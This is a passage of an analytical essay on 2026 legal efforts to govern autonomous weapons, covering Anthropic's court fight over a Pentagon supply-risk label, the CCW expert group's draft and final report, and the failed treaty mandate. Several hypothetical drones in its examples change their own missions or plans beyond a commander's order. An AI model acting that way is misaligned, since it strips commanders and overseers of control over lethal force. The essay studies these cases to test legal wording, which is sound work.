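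Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes its argument that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not decided by 20 November. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it, but Lin's ruling sets aside the wider ban on doing business with Anthropic. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal that ruling.

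Both courts decided whether the government could exclude a supplier in this way, not how much human control the law requires over a weapon or whether Claude is reliable enough to run one. Even if Anthropic won completely, the Pentagon would not have to accept the company's limit. Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals judges in May that the government could choose not to buy Claude if it did not meet the government's needs.

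## The UN text of 2026 and the failure to open treaty negotiations

Since 2014, governments have argued under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) about how much human control the law requires over a weapon, a question neither court in the Anthropic case had to decide. Any CCW member can block a decision. In September 2026, the governments' experts agreed on a detailed text about autonomous weapons, but in November the members could not agree to negotiate a treaty based on it.

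### Twelve years of talks

The CCW's members decided in 2013 to hold informal expert meetings, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, and the first took place in May 2014. In 2017 they moved the talks to a formal Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS). The group agreed on 11 guiding principles in 2019. In 2023 the members asked it for "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the result would be legally binding. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, wrote a draft in 2024 and kept revising it until September 2026. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that 42 countries in September 2025, and more than 70 a year later, considered the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations. UNODA's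 *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* records that the UN Secretary-General had wanted states to conclude a treaty by 2026.

### The draft of December 2025

The *Rolling text* of the GGE on LAWS (2025), dated 18 December, takes a two-tier approach. It would prohibit autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully, and it would prohibit using any autonomous weapon whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. For other weapons and uses, it calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which diplomats had adopted in place of "meaningful human control". The required control can vary with the context, as in British policy. The draft does not define the phrase, but it lists measures that states "should" take to ensure such control. Each of its main clauses can be applied to the river order.

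The December draft characterises an autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. A provisional version from November 2024, quoted by the Congressional Research Service (2025), used "identify and/or select". Suppose a commander picks out one tank, and a drone then finds it and fires by itself. The drone has identified and engaged the tank but has not selected it, so the 2024 wording could cover this drone, but the December wording probably does not.

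A sub-clause adds that a system still counts as autonomous even if a person has set the parameters of its targets. The draft therefore covers the second machine, which attacks listed types of vehicle inside a box, even though an officer wrote the list and drew the box. British ministers had treated setting such limits as human control. Under the draft, limits could count towards control but could not exempt the weapon from the rules. The draft also covers the fourth machine, which makes its own plan from the order, unless an officer selects its targets.

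Under the draft, states should also restrict the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of attacks a weapon may carry out by itself. The river order gives a place and an end time but no target types or maximum number of attacks. The commander would have to add something like "armoured vehicles only, six attacks at most". The draft sets no figures, so an order allowing 600 attacks over three months would also contain every required limit, though it might fail the separate requirement that people can anticipate the effects.

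Another measure would confine weapons to a defined perimeter and to "military objects". Read literally, it would let the second machine attack tanks but not soldiers crossing in boats, a limit similar to the one the Red Cross proposes. It would also be a reason to stop the fourth machine from blowing open the weir. But its stated aim is to protect civilians, so a government could argue that it was not meant to protect soldiers.

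Under the draft, people should be able to deactivate a weapon in time "and/or" the weapon should be able to destroy or disable itself. Because of the "or", a weapon that shuts itself down at dawn could satisfy this clause even if enemy jamming prevented the commander from contacting it all night.

The most important clause for a machine acting on intent is that states should ensure a system cannot "significantly" modify its mission parameters without human intervention, including through learning during the operation. The fifth machine breaks this rule when it gives up the crossing to trap the enemy on the near bank. The second machine would break it if it extended its own box.

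The fourth machine is as hard to classify under the draft as under the French rules, because the draft does not define "mission parameter". If the parameters are only the purpose, area and end time, a machine that switches from strikes to smoke has not changed any of them. If they also include the plan that the commander approved, the machine needs her permission to switch. The word "significantly" is also open to argument, since the state using the weapon would be the first to judge whether searching an extra kilometre was significant.

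### What changed by September

The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The table compares it with the December draft. The September entries rely on the adopted characterisation, the account of the report by in den Bosch, and what governments and the press said about the changes.

| Subject | Draft of 18 December 2025 | Report of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of the system | A "functionally integrated" combination of weapons and technology | A combination "operating together" |
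| What it can do | Identify, select and engage a target | The same, "in a way that results in loss of life" |
| Targets set by people | Setting parameters does not exempt a system | Setting a category does not exempt it, but choosing a specific group may |
| Making and transferring unlawful systems | States shall refrain | No such clause |
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment" |
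| Law that applies to human control | International law, especially humanitarian law | International law applicable in armed conflict |
| Ethics | Due regard for ethical considerations | No such clause |
| Review of targets | A person assesses legal obligations, especially the effects of target selection | No requirement to review targets the AI selects |
| Changes to the mission | No significant change without human intervention | No such limit |
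| Predictability and reliability | Not named, but people must be able to anticipate effects | Not required by name, but people must be able to understand anticipated effects |
| Responsibility | Stays with people | Still included, with less on how to apply it |

Some of these changes happened in public. On 3 September, in den Bosch told the group that he had removed the paragraph on manufacturing and transfer. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he said that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" could weaken duties that states already had, so he left the matter for a future negotiation. Austria and Brazil regretted the removal but accepted it.

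The last hours of the talks were held in private. NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026) relays a Washington Post investigation which found that American and Russian representatives had removed several safeguards. The Post based its findings on documents and three people familiar with the talks. Huxiu (2026), a Chinese technology site, lists three of the safeguards: that weapons operate predictably and reliably, that users consider ethics, and that people review targets identified by AI before a strike. It also reports that the two countries each brought roughly ten lawyers, nearly twice as many as other delegations, and that small delegations could not keep up with the edits over some 15 hours.

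The December draft does not mention predictability or reliability by name. Both were in the text by 1 September, when Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) urged states to keep provisions making weapons "predictable, reliable, traceable, and explainable", but they were gone three days later. In a United Nations transcript, one delegation objected that these words have separate technical meanings, and that a system needs only enough predictability to inform human judgement. The objection is reasonable, but it supports adding "sufficiently" to the requirement rather than deleting it.

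According to in den Bosch, the report still requires that people can understand how a weapon will be used and what effects to expect in different circumstances. He had earlier weakened this requirement from ensuring that people do understand to ensuring that they can, because understanding is difficult to guarantee. The commander of the fourth machine might meet the weaker requirement by having access to test results she never read.

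The text no longer requires human review of AI-selected targets. A person who reviewed every target and could reject it would be intervening in the selection, so the weapon would no longer fit the characterisation. The nearest clause in the December draft is weaker and calls for a person to assess legal obligations, particularly the effects of the weapon's targeting functions, which an officer might do before launch. The deleted requirement would have most affected systems like the fourth machine, if it submits its strikes for approval, but those systems fall largely outside the text anyway.

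The mission clause apparently stayed in the text until the final evening. Human Rights Watch welcomed a version on 1 September under which only a person could change a weapon's target and mission parameters. On 4 September, before the group adjourned to finish the report, Türkiye was still commenting on the clause. The following week, at a preparatory meeting transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, France listed limits on systems changing their own mission parameters among the missing elements. France had accepted the report without the clause, although it was the part of the text closest to France's own definition of a fully autonomous weapon.

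At the same meeting, Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute. Panama regretted the loss of ethical considerations and of guidance on applying human judgement and control in practice. The United States called the report a "collective success" and said the group had simply lacked time to agree on some subjects, including how to review modified systems. Human Rights Watch judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the text did not reflect all the progress made but was still a sufficient basis for negotiations.

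### What the new characterisation covers

Before the report was adopted, in den Bosch said for the record that he understood the characterisation to depend on what a system can do, not on the purpose its makers designed it for, according to a United Nations transcript. The group had considered and rejected definitions based on purpose or primary function. The phrase about loss of life therefore does not exempt a weapon that could kill but that an army uses only against empty vehicles. A drone that can select and attack targets alone is also covered, even if its manufacturer calls it a reconnaissance aircraft.

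He also distinguished a category of targets from a "specific group of targets" that the people planning the attack have chosen. A machine that chooses what to attack within a category is autonomous. The text has the same gap as the US directive, which makes the same distinction. If the commander names a particular tank company, the fourth machine could fall outside the characterisation even though it plans the entire attack.

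Aurel Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) calls the formula a mixed success. Sari focuses on the change from "functionally integrated" to "operating together". Under the old wording, a component counted as part of the weapon only if the weapon needed it to work. A military weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not count, because the battery can fire without it. In den Bosch said the new wording means the same thing and avoids a term that delegations understood differently. Sari doubts that the meaning is the same, because parts that operate together can have a much looser connection.

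The difference matters for networks of drones like those the Pentagon's Orchestrator would direct. At the river, one drone might spot a tank, a planning program might choose it as a target, and a second drone might fire. Ten minutes later, different drones might do each job. Sari argues that under the new wording, the combination that counts as the weapon can change with circumstances and cannot always be determined in advance. Because the wording is based on capability, a sensor might count as part of an autonomous weapon merely for being able to feed it information. States bound by the 1977 protocol might then have to review the sensor's legality.

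One advantage of this breadth is that the UN wording plausibly covers a planning agent that directs many drones, as long as the planner and drones together select and attack targets without a person. The American directive may not cover such an agent. The breadth also creates a practical problem for legal reviewers, who need to know what they are examining. They could review the planner with each type of drone it may direct, but that list would be open-ended if the planner can connect to any new drone.

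### "Control and human judgment"

In den Bosch also changed the main phrase on the human role from "human judgment and control" to "control and human judgment". The word "human" now applies only to judgment, whereas before it could also apply to control. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the debate at the final session, shows why several governments wanted this change.

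Israel said that treating human judgement and control as a single concept encouraged people to read it as human control throughout the system's operation. In Israel's view, people can exercise judgement through design, operating limits, mission planning and the decision to activate a weapon. Britain argued that human control is only one of several kinds of control that may be needed to comply with the law, and that the essential thing is to keep human judgement. Britain may have in mind controls such as a boundary programmed into a drone, which the software enforces without anyone watching, but which a person used judgement to set.

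Other governments wanted the word "human" to cover both. Panama said that human control was the reason for creating the group and helps to determine who is responsible for a war crime. Portugal insisted that control must be inherently human. Greece and Canada preferred the old word order but accepted the new one. Greece did so because the rest of the text made clear that people exercise the control. The text allowed them to exercise it "directly or indirectly", and Bangladesh worried that their involvement might become remote or merely procedural as a result.

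Ireland proposed that people should keep the capacity to act on their judgement throughout a system's operation. Singapore replied that this implied constant human control, which contradicts the idea of autonomy, and that no one could intervene usefully in air defence when missiles arrive within seconds. The objection is sound for air defence but much weaker for the river example, where the machine waits until dawn and its commander has hours to reconsider, unless the enemy cuts the link.

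The Red Cross took a position between them. It said the law does not necessarily require people to control the weapon directly, but does require them to control its effects in the circumstances of each attack. An officer could meet this requirement without controlling the weapon directly if she set tight enough limits on it. The Red Cross considered limits on targets, time and area the minimum for all autonomous weapons, and wanted the text to restore the dropped reference to the number of attacks. Canada did not regard the measures as obligations or think a state must apply them all together.

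In its statement of 4 September, Türkiye said that the references to control and human judgement set no new legal standard and should not be read as requiring "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use. The statement is Türkiye's interpretation and is not part of the agreed text, but the Red Cross would dispute little of what it says about constant direct control.

Türkiye also said that the mission clause, then still in the draft, allowed a machine to act autonomously within parameters that a person had already authorised. This works well if the parameters are a small area and a short list of vehicles. But if the authorised mission is to deny the crossing until dawn, almost any plan the fourth machine might generate falls within it. Even with the clause, the text would have restrained such a machine only as far as the order did.

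The report is not binding, so the new word order does not change what the law already requires. It could still matter later, because a government that wants to leave the fourth machine unsupervised all night can now cite a text, accepted by consensus, that expressly describes only the judgement as human. A campaigner can answer that the report also recognises control exercised by people.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

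The CCW's members met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 for a review conference, held every few years to decide the treaty's future. They had two main proposals to consider. The seven countries leading the push for a treaty wanted 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and, by the end of that year, a draft protocol that would bind the states that accepted it. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the committee on autonomous weapons, proposed a slower timetable of 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol by the end (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

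Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that 50 states, including France, Germany and Italy, had called in October for a strict negotiating mandate. Britain did not join them. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reports that a dispute over observers' rights disrupted the first day of the conference, after Russia had blocked the agenda.

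*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), by a writer sympathetic to a treaty, describes how the wording changed over the week. A clear majority initially backed a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states supported the one-year deadline. The table shows how the task narrowed.

| Time | What states would do |
|---|---|
| Before the conference | Negotiate a protocol, with a draft by 2028 |
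| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; a "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument by consensus, including prohibitions and restrictions |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | Elaborate an instrument by consensus, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

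Supporters of a treaty made most of the concessions on Friday night. They gave up the promise of a protocol and accepted an instrument with binding and non-binding parts. Russia reportedly still objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". People in the corridors said its delegation had no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations. The conference ended shortly before 5 a.m. on 21 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026).

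"Elaborate" can include writing a treaty, and states can still turn the result into a protocol if they all agree. Russia and the United States would have had a veto over the final text even under a mandate to negotiate. Legally, then, supporters lost less than the change of verb suggests. But a mandate to negotiate a protocol would have committed states to a type of outcome and made it more embarrassing to refuse one later. The current mandate allows the talks to run until 2028 and end in voluntary guidelines.

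### The reasons each side gives

At the preparatory meeting in September, Russia repeated that existing law is enough. It accepts that human control helps ensure autonomous weapons are used lawfully, but wants each state to decide what form that control takes. This makes the commitment hard to assess, because an army that approves every strike and one that only marks out a town as the area for attack could both claim to exercise human control.

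The United States asked for a multi-year mandate with more meetings, and for smaller groups on legal and technical questions, but did not reject an instrument outright. It wanted states to explain how existing law applies and to exchange information about their own practice, which it said would build confidence. Løvold reports that both countries have made clear they prefer open-ended discussions and voluntary guidelines.

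The American argument has some merit. The experts had just failed to agree on how to review a modified weapon, and Sari's analysis shows that even the characterisation leaves basic questions open. A treaty that fixed those terms too early could be a poor fit for the weapons of 2028. India similarly argued that rules need to keep pace with technology and should neither stigmatise it nor hinder legitimate research.

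Austria replied that another discussion mandate would not settle what the group had failed to settle in more than ten years. It wanted legal clarity, because many national interpretations would undermine the law. Switzerland also wanted a binding instrument, though it was open to combining binding and non-binding parts. France was prepared to negotiate but said it would work towards any mandate that could win consensus. China asked for a mandate that everyone could accept.

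Time alone seems unlikely to resolve the dispute. Some things are missing from the September report because states disagreed about them, not because they failed to understand them. The mission clause had been in the text since at least December, and delegations had commented on it repeatedly. Technical work could help define a "mission parameter", but it could not persuade a government to accept a limit if that government wants its machines to be able to change their own missions.

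### The votes in the General Assembly

The UN General Assembly decides by majority, so no single state can block a resolution. Resolution 80/57, which 156 states backed in November 2025, called on the CCW's members to work towards completing their set of elements "with a view to future negotiations".

The 2026 vote went further. On 29 October, 163 states supported a resolution calling on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it, and nine states abstained. About 92 per cent of the states that voted or abstained were in favour. The vote took place in the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament and includes every UN member.

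These resolutions are not binding. The 2026 text mentioned "an instrument", which could be voluntary, and asked for negotiations inside the CCW. A government could therefore vote for it while opposing a binding ban or expecting Russia to block the talks. The votes are good evidence that most states want to move beyond discussion, but weaker evidence that 163 of them would join a treaty.

### A treaty outside the CCW

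After the conference, Løvold concluded that states wanting legal rules would have to pursue them elsewhere. States have done this before. Governments that could not get a full ban on anti-personnel mines through the CCW agreed on a separate treaty in 1997, and another group did the same for cluster munitions in 2008. In 2013, after a few states had blocked consensus on an arms trade treaty, the General Assembly adopted it by vote.

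The main argument for leaving the CCW is its record. Its most recent protocol dates from 2003. Before the conference, Stop Killer Robots had said that states should reject any mandate aimed at less than a protocol as a "meaningless waste of resources". Panama doubted that the expert group was worth keeping just to repeat the past ten years of discussions, and suggested cutting its meetings to five days a year if it had no mandate to negotiate. Outside the CCW, a majority could also restore provisions dropped from the September report, such as the mission clause, and add a ban on weapons that target people.

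Such a treaty might influence countries that refuse to join. Huxiu reports that a Red Cross adviser compared the subject with the mine and cluster munition treaties, which made even non-members reluctant to break their rules. Armies that fight alongside a member may also have to adapt their weapons or plans so that the member can take part.

Russia called moving the subject to another forum counterproductive, and some governments with different aims also warned against it. South Africa wanted a clear negotiating mandate but cautioned against leaving the CCW, because dividing the work among several forums could deepen the divisions between states. South Korea thought rules would be practical and effective only if all the major states took part. India feared parallel sets of rules. Japan and Britain also wanted to keep the work in the CCW, whose 128 members include the largest military powers.

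The comparison with mines also has limits. A mine is a physical object that inspectors can count and destroy, and photographs of mine victims built support for a ban. A drone that selects its own targets can look exactly like one that waits for approval. Outsiders would find it hard to prove that a non-member had let a drone select its own targets, so the stigma would be weaker. Treaty members would also have to accept limits that an enemy they faced in battle had not accepted.

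Panama mentioned a possible middle course under Article 8 of the CCW, which lets a majority of members call a special conference on a new protocol. A single state would no longer be able to block the opening of negotiations, but it could probably still block the result, because the article requires states to adopt a new protocol in the same way as the convention itself, which they adopted by consensus.

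A separate treaty would therefore be more useful for setting a standard than for controlling the armies now closest to fielding machines that plan from an order. Its supporters could start negotiating without leaving the CCW talks, since states may take part in both. Waiting until 2028 to see whether the CCW produces something binding would give governments two more years to buy weapons that a treaty might prohibit. But if supporters start now, Russia and the United States can accuse them of abandoning the forum that includes everyone.
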